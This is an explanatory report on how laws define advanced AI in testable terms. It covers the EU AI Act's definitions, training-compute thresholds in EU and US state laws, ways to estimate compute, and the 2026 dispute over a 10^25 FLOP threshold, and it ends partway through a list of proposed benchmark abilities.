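# Defining advanced AI systems in testable terms for regulation and oversight

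## What makes a definition of AI testable?

Laws on artificial intelligence increasingly set the most advanced systems apart from other software. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, puts extra duties on the providers of the most capable models, and California and New York have since enacted statutes on what they call frontier models. Every such law needs to define the systems it covers. A definition is testable if it comes with a procedure by which different people would reach the same answer on whether a system falls under it. A speed limit is testable in this sense, much more so than a ban on reckless driving, though courts manage to apply both.

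Nobody can enforce or obey a duty without some way to tell who it applies to. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, describes the harm a vague definition can do. A company may spend money complying with a rule that does not apply to it, or ignore one that does and face a penalty, while the public gets weaker protection and more litigation. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites New York's experience with an earlier AI rule to warn that letting companies alone decide whether they are in scope can lead to widespread "null compliance".

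### A description and a number

The most widely copied legal description of AI comes from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and Article 3(1) of the AI Act follows it closely. Under the article, an AI system is "machine-based", operates "with varying levels of autonomy" and "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". It has explicit or implicit objectives, and it "infers" from its input what outputs to produce, for example a decision, a prediction, a recommendation or a piece of content. These outputs must be able to influence a physical or virtual environment.

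Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and the Trump administration later revoked, applied reporting duties to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). This threshold was to apply until the Department of Commerce wrote more detailed criteria. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Training compute is the total number of these steps used to train a model.

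Unlike Article 3(1), the second rule can be applied by counting the operations used in training and comparing the total with a threshold. Two engineers with the same records should reach the same result, and a developer can estimate the total before training begins. People disagree about which operations to include, but those disagreements are only about how to do the count.

### Article 3(1), element by element

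The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide the AI Act's definition into seven elements. The second is autonomy, which Recital 12, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes as "some degree of independence" from human involvement. The Commission interprets this as excluding only systems that people operate manually throughout, so a program that receives typed input and then works out a result by itself is autonomous enough to qualify.

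A definition that requires only some autonomy is easy to apply, but nearly all software meets it. Weitzel's *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review of one hundred legal definitions from sixty-two jurisdictions and international bodies, gives the example of a user who asks a laptop to show a picture of a dog. The laptop sets over two million pixels and the user dictates none of them, so on a literal reading it has some independence. Weitzel suggests either requiring "substantial" autonomy, while conceding that this is still vague, or specifying in law which decision the autonomy must cover, such as firing employees.

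Adaptiveness means that a system keeps learning in use, so the same input may later produce a different result. An inspector could test for this by checking whether the model's internal values change after release, which makes adaptiveness the most testable element of the definition. But it has no legal effect, because under the article a system "may" be adaptive, and the Commission confirms that a system that never learns after release can still qualify.

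Weitzel and the Commission interpret the phrase "implicit objectives" differently. Weitzel takes an implicit objective to be one that follows from an explicit one, and concludes that the law would not cover a rogue system pursuing goals of its own. The Commission takes implicit objectives to be those an observer can deduce from the system's behaviour, so the law would still cover the rogue system.

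The remaining element is inference, which the Commission calls indispensable. Under recital 12, a system that infers goes beyond "basic data processing" through learning, reasoning or modelling, using either machine learning or reasoning from knowledge that experts have encoded. In the handbook by Cavello, Garcia and colleagues (2026), *Defining Technologies of our Time*, the machine learning researcher Margaret Mitchell objects that this excludes older rule-based programs such as the chatbot ELIZA, which people call AI even though they do not infer in any ordinary or technical sense. She also objects that conventional weather forecasting, which few people would call AI, meets the definition because it feeds sensor readings into physics equations. Weitzel adds that the mercury thermometer and the sundial meet it too, since each turns an input into a new statement about the world.

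Weitzel also calls the EU's distinction between AI and "basic data processing" incoherent. Alan Turing showed that a machine able only to read a symbol, change it, move one step, switch rules and halt can carry out any computation, so a large language model is itself a large amount of basic data processing. This argument shows that inspecting a system's operations won't reveal where the line falls. The two categories might still be distinguishable in other ways, just as a novel can be told from a phone book although both consist of letters. For laws aimed at powerful models, Weitzel proposes asking whether a system uses machine learning, meaning that it derived its rules from data rather than having a programmer write them. Development records could settle that in most cases, but the test would exclude hand-written expert systems.

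### The hard case: logistic regression

Logistic regression is a standard statistical method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a borrower will default. It uses past borrowers' records to find how much weight to give income, existing debts and other factors, then applies those weights to estimate a new applicant's probability of default. A bank's scoring model might contain a dozen such weights. Because a computer learned them from data, the model appears to count as machine learning under recital 12.

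The Commission nevertheless excludes from the definition systems that speed up or approximate "well established optimisation methods", and gives linear and logistic regression as examples. It reasons that such models can infer but do not go beyond basic data processing, and that many years of established use may indicate this. In a later paragraph, it also excludes any system whose performance a basic statistical learning rule could match, even if the system technically uses machine learning.

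The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) argues in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) that logistic regression is still within the Act. The exclusion appears under a heading about mathematical optimisation, and the Commission itself distinguishes making a computation run faster from adjusting a decision-making model, which is what a regression does when it helps decide who receives public benefits. ICCL also calls the appeal to years of use bizarre, since a method's age has no bearing on whether it learns. ICCL was writing about the February 2025 version of the guidelines, but the passages it criticised are all in the final July text.

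Lawyers writing at the same time interpreted the passage in the opposite way. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) welcomed the suggestion that regression methods could fall out of scope, but objected that the examples of what is in and out of scope lack an obvious logic. The objection is fair, because the Commission lists "search and optimisation methods" among AI techniques and then excludes a chess program that works by searching through possible moves.

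ICCL's reading fits the Act's purpose better, because a wrongly refused benefit does the same harm however old the method behind it. But informed readers have reached opposite conclusions about the same kind of model, and the bank cannot settle the question by measuring anything. The Commission warns against applying the definition mechanically, says that no automatic determination is possible, and notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. It can accept this looseness partly because Article 3(1) is only the first test. Most AI systems face no requirements under the Act, since the heavier duties depend on further tests. A law that imposed costly duties on every system meeting such a loose definition would be much harder to defend.

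### What a legal definition has to do

The legal researcher Jonas Schuett has set out six requirements for a good legal definition, and *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review of the field's terms, adopts them as a starting point. A definition should not be over-inclusive (covering cases the rule was not meant for) or under-inclusive (missing cases it was meant for). It should also be precise, understandable, practicable and flexible. The review mentions a possible seventh requirement, that a developer should be able to tell before release, and ideally before development, whether the rule will cover its model.

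These aims conflict, and older technology law has examples. In the 1990s, US export controls identified high-performance computers by their speed, starting at 195 million theoretical operations per second. The rule was precise, but ordinary commercial machines soon exceeded the threshold, officials had to update it six times within a decade, and the unit itself eventually became obsolete. The Outer Space Treaty failed in another way. It banned placing weapons of mass destruction "in orbit", and the Soviet Union developed a system that could send nuclear weapons through space without, strictly speaking, placing them in orbit. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* uses the term "governance misspecification" for such cases, in which a law's terms stop matching its purpose.

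Reducing one kind of error can also increase the other, as two versions of SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, show. The May 2024 version covered a model if its training compute exceeded 10^26 operations *or* if it could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with that much compute. The final version required newly trained models to meet both the compute threshold *and* a training cost above $100 million. The performance alternative protected against missing cheap but capable models in later years, while the cost requirement protected against burdening developers of models that had become cheap to train. Drafters have to decide which error they would rather make, and Weitzel suggests that the answer depends on the field. An over-inclusive definition is the safer error for autonomous weapons, where the main fear is that developers will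 design around the rule. For telemarketing, missing a few nuisance calls matters less than imposing compliance costs on every app developer.

Vague wording is appealing because an agency or court can extend it to new technology. Weitzel objects that it deters cautious companies and attracts those willing to gamble on how an enforcer will read it.

### From measurement to capability to risk

Regulators cannot measure risk directly, so they use a proxy, something easy to measure that stands in for what the law is meant to address. Training compute is a proxy for a model's capabilities, which are in turn a proxy for the harm it might cause. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* warns that definitions built from nested proxies are especially likely to stop serving their purpose.

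The first link holds because models have tended to become more capable as developers used more compute to train them. It weakens whenever developers learn to get more capability from each operation. A count of training operations also misses capability that comes from elsewhere. Weitzel's example is OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model that advanced mainly by doing more computation after the user entered a question.

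A regulator can instead test capability directly. The usual tool is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets people compare models. Evaluation is the broader term for any structured test of a model or system, including benchmarks, probing by experts, and trials with human participants. However, a test score may not reflect the ability the test is meant to measure, a problem known as construct validity. Results also arrive only after training, which is too late for any duty that concerns how the developer trains the model.

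The risk a capability creates depends on circumstances outside the model. A system that only a government agency can use poses different dangers from the same system on the open internet, and some highly capable models may be demonstrably low-risk. Defining advanced AI by its risk would address this, but risk is even harder to measure than capability.

Any threshold has two further problems. Most risks rise gradually, as Bommasani and colleagues point out, but a threshold divides models at a single point, so two nearly identical systems can face different duties. Thresholds are also subject to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. A developer that knows the threshold has a reason to keep its model just below it.

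### Four kinds of test

Laws and proposals use four kinds of test, which take measurements at different points. Bommasani and colleagues suggest judging any measured quantity by when it can first be measured, how much people agree on how to measure it, and whether outsiders can verify it.

| What the test looks at | Example | When a developer can know the answer | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
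| Inputs | Training compute above 10^26 FLOP | Before training, as an estimate | Outsiders may need to monitor the developer's computing resources |
| General capability | Scores across a broad range of benchmarks | After training | Agreeing on what to measure and how |
| Dangerous capability | Skill at finding software vulnerabilities | After training | Judging what level of skill creates a serious danger |
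| The developer | Revenue or number of employees | Before any model exists | Size reveals little about a particular model |

Bommasani and colleagues advise choosing a test that fits the rule's purpose. A legislature that wants to spare start-ups should use company size, as US workplace-safety rules do in partly exempting businesses with at most ten employees from keeping injury logs. If the aim is to prevent misuse, the test should be dangerous capabilities. They also treat a product's impact, such as its number of commercial users, as a basis for thresholds. Under the AI Act, the number of users is one of several factors in deciding whether a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

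### Statutory and agency definitions

Legislatures enact statutory definitions, and agencies issue regulatory definitions, normally under powers the legislature has given them. A statutory definition has more democratic legitimacy and is harder to challenge in court, but amending it takes another act of the legislature. Agencies can usually move faster and bring more technical expertise. Many regimes put a general description in the statute and the numbers in a regulation. SB 1047 would have let its agency change the compute figures from 2027, but not the $100 million cost floor. The Commission's guidance on AI systems has less force than either kind of definition because it is not binding.

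This division of labour has become less secure in the United States. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that federal courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, an agency can still define a term where Congress has explicitly directed it to, but its power to do so is in doubt where Congress only implied it. Nicholas Garcia, introducing the handbook by Cavello and colleagues, therefore overstates the ruling when he concludes that Congress can no longer hand the job of defining terms to agencies.

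The paper's example is the "small electric motor", which the Department of Energy defined in 2010 as a motor of 0.25 to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that anything above 1 horsepower was too powerful to be small. In 2011 a court found the statute ambiguous and deferred to the department. The department would probably have a harder time defending its definition today, because Congress had told it to set efficiency standards for small electric motors but had never expressly told it to define them.

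## How well does training compute work as the legal test?

The European Union and three US states have enacted laws on the most capable general-purpose models, and all four use training compute to decide which models they cover. They differ on the compute threshold, and even more on what should happen when a developer exceeds it.

### Thresholds in force and proposed

Article 51 of the EU AI Act sets out when a general-purpose AI model (one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks) counts as a model with systemic risk, which gives its provider extra duties. The main criterion is "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Because these are hard to establish directly, the article presumes that a model has them if its provider used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it.

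The threshold is a starting point, and officials can correct its results in both directions. A provider can rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* lists the evidence the Commission weighs when it does this, including the number of parameters, the training data and benchmark results.

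The American figure of 10^26 is the interim threshold from Executive Order 14110. The order also described the models it was aimed at, which had at least tens of billions of parameters and performed well at tasks posing a serious security risk, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. But training compute alone determined who had to report, so a developer above the threshold had to report even if it could prove its model was weak. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, presumably because a specialised model can be dangerous at a size that would be unremarkable in a chatbot. The Commission also uses 10^23, but as a sign that a model is general-purpose.

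President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state laws still use its compute threshold. According to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, a think-tank analysis from August 2026, California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. New York's RAISE Act originally added a minimum compute cost of $100 million and also covered distilled models, which learn from the outputs of larger ones. Amendments in March 2026 replaced both provisions with California's wording. Illinois adopted a matching definition in SB 315. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison by the American Enterprise Institute, confirms that all three states have enacted their laws.

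| Measure | Compute threshold | Legal effect | Exceptions and additions | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10^25 | Presumption of high-impact capabilities, and so of systemic risk | Provider can rebut; Commission can designate models below the line | In force |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26, or 10^23 for mainly biological sequence data | Duty to report to the federal government | Commerce Department could replace the criteria | Revoked January 2025 |
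| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Model is a frontier model | Strictest duties only for developers with revenue of $500 million or more | Enacted |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Model is a frontier model | Cost floor and distillation clause removed in March 2026 | Enacted |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Model is a frontier model | Definition matches California's | Enacted |
| Great American AI Act | 10^26 | Model would be a frontier model | Definition matches California's | House discussion draft |
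| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | 10^26 | Model would be a frontier model | Duties rise with the developer's size; number adjustable by rule | Introduced July 2026, not enacted |

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, published the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft, and the FRONTIER Act grew out of it. LawAI, the institute behind *Legal Considerations*, called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework but doubted that it would pass soon. Restrepo (2026), in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, reports that three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July and that the House referred it to two committees. The bill would override the three state laws. Because it uses the same 10^26 threshold, passing it would change what developers have to do much more than which models count as frontier models.

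### How to estimate training compute

A language model consists largely of numerical values called parameters, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. The text arrives in tokens, pieces that are on average a little shorter than a word. To process one token, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, or two operations. Training then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as many operations again. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

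training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in training, counting repeats.

Suppose a company trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 63% of the EU threshold and about 6% of the American one. To reach the EU threshold, the company would need to train the same model on about 24 trillion tokens.

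Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters, in July 2024 after training it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which agrees with the figure Meta published. That is nearly four times the EU threshold but under 40% of the American one. EU law would therefore presume that the model has high-impact capabilities, but California law would not classify it as a frontier model.

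The formula needs an adjustment for mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters. N has to be the number of parameters used for each token, not the total. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the estimate is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 671 billion would give about 6 × 10^25 and wrongly place the model above the EU threshold.

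A regulator can also estimate compute from the hardware, by multiplying the chips' total running time by their maximum speed and by the share of that speed the developer achieved. Meta reported about 30.8 million chip-hours for Llama 3.1 405B. The chips, Nvidia H100s, can perform nearly 10^15 operations per second at the precision Meta used, and Meta reported achieving around 40% of that. The product is about 4.4 × 10^25 operations, 16% above the other estimate. Part of the gap probably comes from time when the chips were running but training wasn't progressing. Both estimates give the model the same legal status in both jurisdictions, and a gap of that size would matter only for a model very close to a threshold.

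### Why legislators chose compute

Training compute is appealing as a legal test mainly because a developer can calculate it before training starts. By then, the developer has to have chosen the model's size and the amount of data, and reserved the chips. The AI Act makes use of this by requiring a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will meet it, which can happen well before training ends. Capability scores would come too late for duties that apply during training, such as protecting a powerful model from theft.

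Compute is also a better guide to capability than parameters or training tokens, which a law could count just as objectively. *Legal Considerations* notes that policy researchers often regard compute as the most reliable of the three, because it correlates most closely with performance and is difficult to manipulate. Counting parameters alone would wrongly rank OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, ahead of the 70-billion-parameter model described above. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, two and a half times as many, but OpenAI trained it on only about 300 billion tokens, so its training compute was roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP, a twentieth of the smaller model's.

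A training run above 10^26 FLOP would have cost more than $100 million in 2024, so no university department or hobbyist was going to exceed a compute threshold set at that level by accident. This also spared legislators from writing exemptions for them, at least while compute stayed expensive.

Training compute is easy to verify for the developer, and for a regulator with access to the developer's records. It is harder for outsiders, because the companies with the most capable closed models rarely publish parameter or token counts. Researchers have to infer compute from the number of chips a company is thought to own, the length of a training run or the model's performance, and these estimates can easily be wrong by a factor of two. Under a threshold of 10^26 operations, an error that size hardly matters for a model at 10^27, but it could change the legal result for one at 8 × 10^25, where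 the regulator would need the records.

### Where the numbers came from

The Center for Data Innovation writes that there is "no strong technical basis" for the thresholds. No experiment has shown that models become dangerous at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, and there is little reason to expect danger to begin at a power of ten. It is also hard to explain in terms of risk why the American threshold is ten times the European one, since a model that could help someone make a weapon in the United States could do the same in Europe.

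The rationale for the numbers was novelty. According to *Legal Considerations*, the most capable models of 2024 had used 5 × 10^25 FLOP or less. A model trained with 10^26 would have used at least twice as much compute as any model regulators had seen, and nobody could confidently predict its abilities. The EU set its threshold closer to the models of its day. The Commission said at the time that the threshold would capture OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini.

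Other fields also regulate things for being unfamiliar. Under the US Toxic Substances Control Act, a manufacturer needs a licence to make any "new chemical substance", meaning one that is not on the Environmental Protection Agency's list. As the agency learns about more chemicals, it adds them to the list, and they stop counting as new. A fixed compute threshold does not adjust in this way. The first model to exceed 10^26 was xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, sixteen months after the executive order. By late 2026 the leading models had used roughly 10^27, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. The threshold was originally twice the size of the largest known training runs and is now about a tenth of it, so novelty no longer justifies it.

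A compute threshold is somewhat arbitrary, as is any threshold, including a speed limit of 50 kilometres per hour. But a speed limit is easier to defend because the relationship between speed and injury is stable and well measured. The capability that a given amount of compute produces is not stable, and a model trained with 10^26 FLOP in ten years' time will be far more capable than one trained with the same amount today.

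### The same capability for less compute

Developers keep finding better training methods, cleaner data and more efficient model designs, so the compute needed for a given level of ability falls. Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that tracks the size and number of AI models, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of language-modelling performance had been halving about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. If that pace continued, a level of performance that required 10^26 FLOP in October 2023, when President Biden signed the order, would require about 4.4 × 10^24 three years later, less than half the EU threshold. With a halving time of fourteen months, the figure would be 1.7 × 10^25, still above the EU threshold, and with five months it would be under 10^24.

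Comparisons between individual models show the same effect. DeepSeek reported that V3 beat Llama 3.1 405B on most of the benchmarks it ran, although V3 used less than a tenth of the training compute and came out only five months later. Developers choose which benchmarks to report, so the comparison shouldn't carry too much weight. But EU law presumes that Llama, the weaker model on those tests, has high-impact capabilities, while V3 used only about a third of the compute needed to trigger that presumption.

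A developer can also start from a model that already exists. The Center for Data Innovation names four techniques that produce a cheaper model with much of the original's behaviour:

- Distillation trains a small "student" model to imitate the outputs of a large "teacher".
- Quantization stores a model's parameters with fewer digits, which makes it smaller and cheaper to run.
- Pruning deletes the parameters that contribute least.
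- Sparse upcycling converts an ordinary model into a mixture-of-experts model, reusing parameters that are already trained.

Distillation is the most awkward of these for a compute threshold. A regulator can reasonably attribute a parent model's training compute to a quantized or pruned version of it, but a distilled student is a new model with its own training run. Suppose a developer trains a student with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, and has Llama 3.1 405B process the same text so that the student can copy its predictions. The student's own training takes 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12), or 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, far below every general threshold in the table. Running the teacher takes about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, at two operations per parameter per token because the teacher is not being trained. Whether the student exceeds the EU threshold therefore depends on whether the teacher's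 compute is counted. New York's original law dealt with this by explicitly naming distilled models, but the March 2026 amendments removed that provision, the only one in the state laws written for this case.

Training compute leaves out the compute a model uses after training, as in Weitzel's example of OpenAI's o1, and the omission can be large. A model with 70 billion parameters uses about 1.4 × 10^11 operations to produce each token, so a plain answer of 500 tokens takes 7 × 10^13. If the model first writes out 50,000 tokens of reasoning, the answer takes about a hundred times as many operations and may be much better, but the training compute stays the same. A billion of these longer answers would take 7 × 10^24 operations, more than the whole training run.

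The omission is only partial, because models have to be trained to reason usefully at length. Developers do this through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. SB 53 expressly adds the compute used for reinforcement learning and fine-tuning to that of the original training run. The 6ND formula covers only the original run, so a developer that relied on it alone would underestimate its legal total. A company could still make a finished model stronger by giving it more time to reason or by running many copies together, and no threshold in the table would reflect the change.

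### How many models exceed each line

A fixed threshold becomes under-inclusive as training gets more efficient, because dangerous models can fall below it, but growing budgets also make it over-inclusive. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP, from 12 developers. The Center for Data Innovation cites Epoch's projection that roughly 30 notable models will exceed the US threshold of 10^26 FLOP by 2027, and more than 200 by 2030. That projection implies that the number would nearly double each year, and that the 10^26 threshold would cover about as many models in 2027 as the 10^25 threshold did in 2025.

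Such projections assume that companies will keep increasing their spending on training, which they may not. They also count models, whereas the burden of a law falls on companies. The 30 models of 2025 came from a dozen developers, and a single company may release several models above the threshold each year under the same safety procedures. Revenue limits like California's reduce the burden further. The "compliance tax" that the Center says over-inclusion imposes on developers of harmless models is therefore real, but smaller than a count of 200 models suggests. The Center's stronger objection is that legislators wanted an exceptional regime for a handful of systems, and that a regulator receiving safety documents for hundreds will have less time for each.

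Whether the threshold is now too low or too high depends on which models the law is meant to cover. If it is meant to cover only the few most advanced models, the threshold has to rise as the leading companies use more compute. If it is meant to cover models that can do a certain kind of damage, the threshold has to fall as that ability takes less compute to produce, so one number cannot serve both aims. Raising it to 10^27 would restore a short list of frontier models but exempt every model at 5 × 10^26, including some that are more capable than anything that existed when the laws were drafted. The EU's definition of high-impact capabilities refers to the most advanced models, which suggests the first aim. The American laws refer to frontier models but define the catastrophes they are meant to prevent in absolute terms, as mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage, which suggests the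 second.

### The 2026 dispute over 10^25

This ambiguity became a political argument in the autumn of 2026. In June, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had proposed federal regulation in its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026). The framework would apply to developers of models requiring more than 10^25 FLOP if they also earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* (2026) concluded that this would cover Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta.

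On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the draft translated the framework's ideas into legislative language (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Most of the criticism came from advocates of stricter regulation. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by persuading a federal court of a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, compared the draft unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act, mainly because the draft set no standards for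 the outside evaluators and made dangerous models so hard to block. Anthropic promised to rewrite the part on overriding state laws.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, attacked the draft from the opposite side. In a 17 October post, reported in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he asked whether 10^25 FLOP was still the frontier. He wrote that some of the bill's ideas might be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that as drafted "it will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On 30 November he pointed out that the threshold is about a hundred times below the compute of the leading models. On this view, smaller firms would struggle with costs that large laboratories can easily absorb, so a rule presented as a safety measure would protect established companies from competition.

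Sacks is right that a model trained with 10^25 FLOP is no longer near the frontier. The argument about start-ups is weaker, at least against the June framework, because the developer must also pass the revenue or spending test. A start-up below those amounts would have no obligations, however much compute it used. The complaint is about what would "eventually" happen to start-ups, and most of those affected would no longer be small by then.

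Models trained with 10^25 FLOP may still be dangerous. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, 10^25 FLOP in late 2026 can produce about the same abilities as 8 × 10^25 FLOP did two years earlier. According to *Legal Considerations*, that is more compute than any known model had used when the paper was written. People who thought the leading models of 2024 posed no catastrophic risk can accept this and still agree with Sacks. But those who want the law to cover a dangerous ability wherever it appears have reason to prefer the lower threshold, and to expect that even 10^25 will one day be too high. Anthropic acknowledges in its framework that the FLOP needed to train dangerous models may fall, and that a threshold based on capabilities may then make sense.

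### Compute as a first filter

Many defenders of compute thresholds accept most of these objections and propose a more limited role for the thresholds. LawAI's *Comments on the Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* calls them an "excellent initial filter" and recommends pairing them with other tools. It considers capability evaluations particularly promising and also mentions exemptions and tiered requirements. Under such a scheme, a developer whose model exceeded the threshold would have to notify the regulator and test the model, and the heavier duties would depend on the results.

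When a threshold alone decides who bears expensive duties, both kinds of error are serious, and a legislature has to find a figure that balances them. A threshold used only as a first filter should be set low. If it catches a harmless model, the developer only has to file a notification and run some tests, but a dangerous model that it misses may never be tested. That is a reason to choose 10^25 over 10^26, provided that the first-stage duties are light. Much of the dispute over Anthropic's draft could be settled this way, since Sacks objects to the cost of being covered. It would not satisfy someone who thinks that evaluations are expensive, and serious testing for biological or cyber risks may well be expensive for a small developer.

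The Center for Data Innovation would go further and have a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, write a definition based on capabilities relevant to the risks in question. But developers release new models constantly, most of them small or lightly modified, and no agency could test them all. Choosing which ones to test would still require an inexpensive measurement available in advance, and nobody in this debate has proposed a better one than compute.

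Of the laws in force, the AI Act comes closest to using compute as a filter. A provider whose model was trained with more than 10^25 operations can contest the presumption with evidence about the model's capabilities, whereas under California's law a developer above 10^26 has no equivalent way to contest the classification. However, the AI Act's duties apply before any test of the model, and the provider has to show that the presumption is wrong. The Commission can also designate a model regardless of its training compute, which could cover models like DeepSeek-V3 that would fall below both thresholds. But someone first has to notice the model, and the decision has to rest on evidence of what it can do.

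## How can a regulator test whether a model is general-purpose?

Under the AI Act, only a general-purpose AI model can be a model with systemic risk, so a regulator has to establish first whether a model is general-purpose. Providers of general-purpose models must also document them for companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, although some open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. Article 3(63) defines a model as general-purpose if it shows "significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" and can be built into a variety of other systems. The definition excludes models still in research or prototyping.

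The article gives no way to count tasks. Translating from French and translating from German could be one task or two, and the article doesn't specify how well a model must do either. Two recitals help a little. Recital 98 says that a model should count as general-purpose if it has at least a billion parameters and learned from a large amount of data by self-supervision, which means predicting parts of the data from other parts. Recital 99 gives large generative models as a typical example.

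### The Commission's criterion

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model should count as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can either generate language (text or speech) or turn text into images or video. The Commission thought a list of required capabilities would be unworkable, and it wanted a test simple enough for small companies. It chose language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason.

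The 10^23 FLOP figure is meant to match the recital's billion parameters. By the formula 6 × N × D, a model of that size reaches it after training on nearly 17 trillion tokens. A billion-parameter model trained on 5 trillion tokens would use only 3 × 10^22 FLOP and so fall below the criterion, even though the recital arguably covers it. The Commission had proposed a different figure in its consultation, but changed it because it decided that some of its example models, which came from academic groups and research non-profits, were unrepresentative of what the Act should cover.

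The Commission's own examples show that the criterion is over-inclusive. A model that only transcribes speech meets it at 10^24 FLOP, as do models that only read text aloud or generate sound effects, but the Commission says none of these is general-purpose. The Commission also treats a model that sharpens images as meeting the criterion because it generates images. That model doesn't fit, because the criterion mentions only text-to-image and text-to-video models, and a sharpening model starts from an image.

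The criterion also excludes some general-purpose models. It would exclude a model that could operate many kinds of robot but produced only movements, however much compute its training used. It would also exclude a capable language model trained very efficiently with less than 10^23 FLOP.

The guidelines deal with both errors through an exception, which excludes models that meet the criterion but lack significant generality and includes models that miss it but have significant generality. Classification therefore depends again on the wording that the numerical criterion was supposed to replace. The Commission considers a model that turns text into pictures general enough to qualify, since people can use the pictures for many tasks, but suggests that a model that turns text into songs may perform only a narrow set of tasks. People use songs for many things too, and a provider has no procedure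 for working out why the first model is general and the second narrow.

### Measuring ability instead of compute

In a footnote, the Commission leaves open using benchmarks later. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could work. The researchers wrote it for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, but it represents their own views. They leave the choice of threshold to the authorities.

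In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) reject averaging a model's benchmark scores, because a percentage depends on how hard the questions are. For example, they report results for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to which DeepSeek transferred some of the ability of its reasoning model R1 by distillation. The model scores 90.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 13.3% on the hard half of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems. Both benchmarks test mathematical reasoning, but a regulator could not tell from either score alone how good the model is at mathematics.

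In the procedure that Burden and colleagues propose, evaluators first specify what they will test, including any tools the model may use. They then drop any model that can't take instructions for varied tasks. This screen would probably remove the transcriber, the image sharpener and a chess program before the evaluators gave them any test questions.

The next step is to choose what to measure. Burden and colleagues start from a list of 14 cognitive abilities that earlier researchers adapted from the psychology of human intelligence, and keep four:

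- attention and search, which means finding the relevant information in a mass of material;
- comprehension and expression, with separate scores for understanding and for producing language;
- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction, which includes generalising from examples;
- quantitative and logical reasoning, again with two separate scores.

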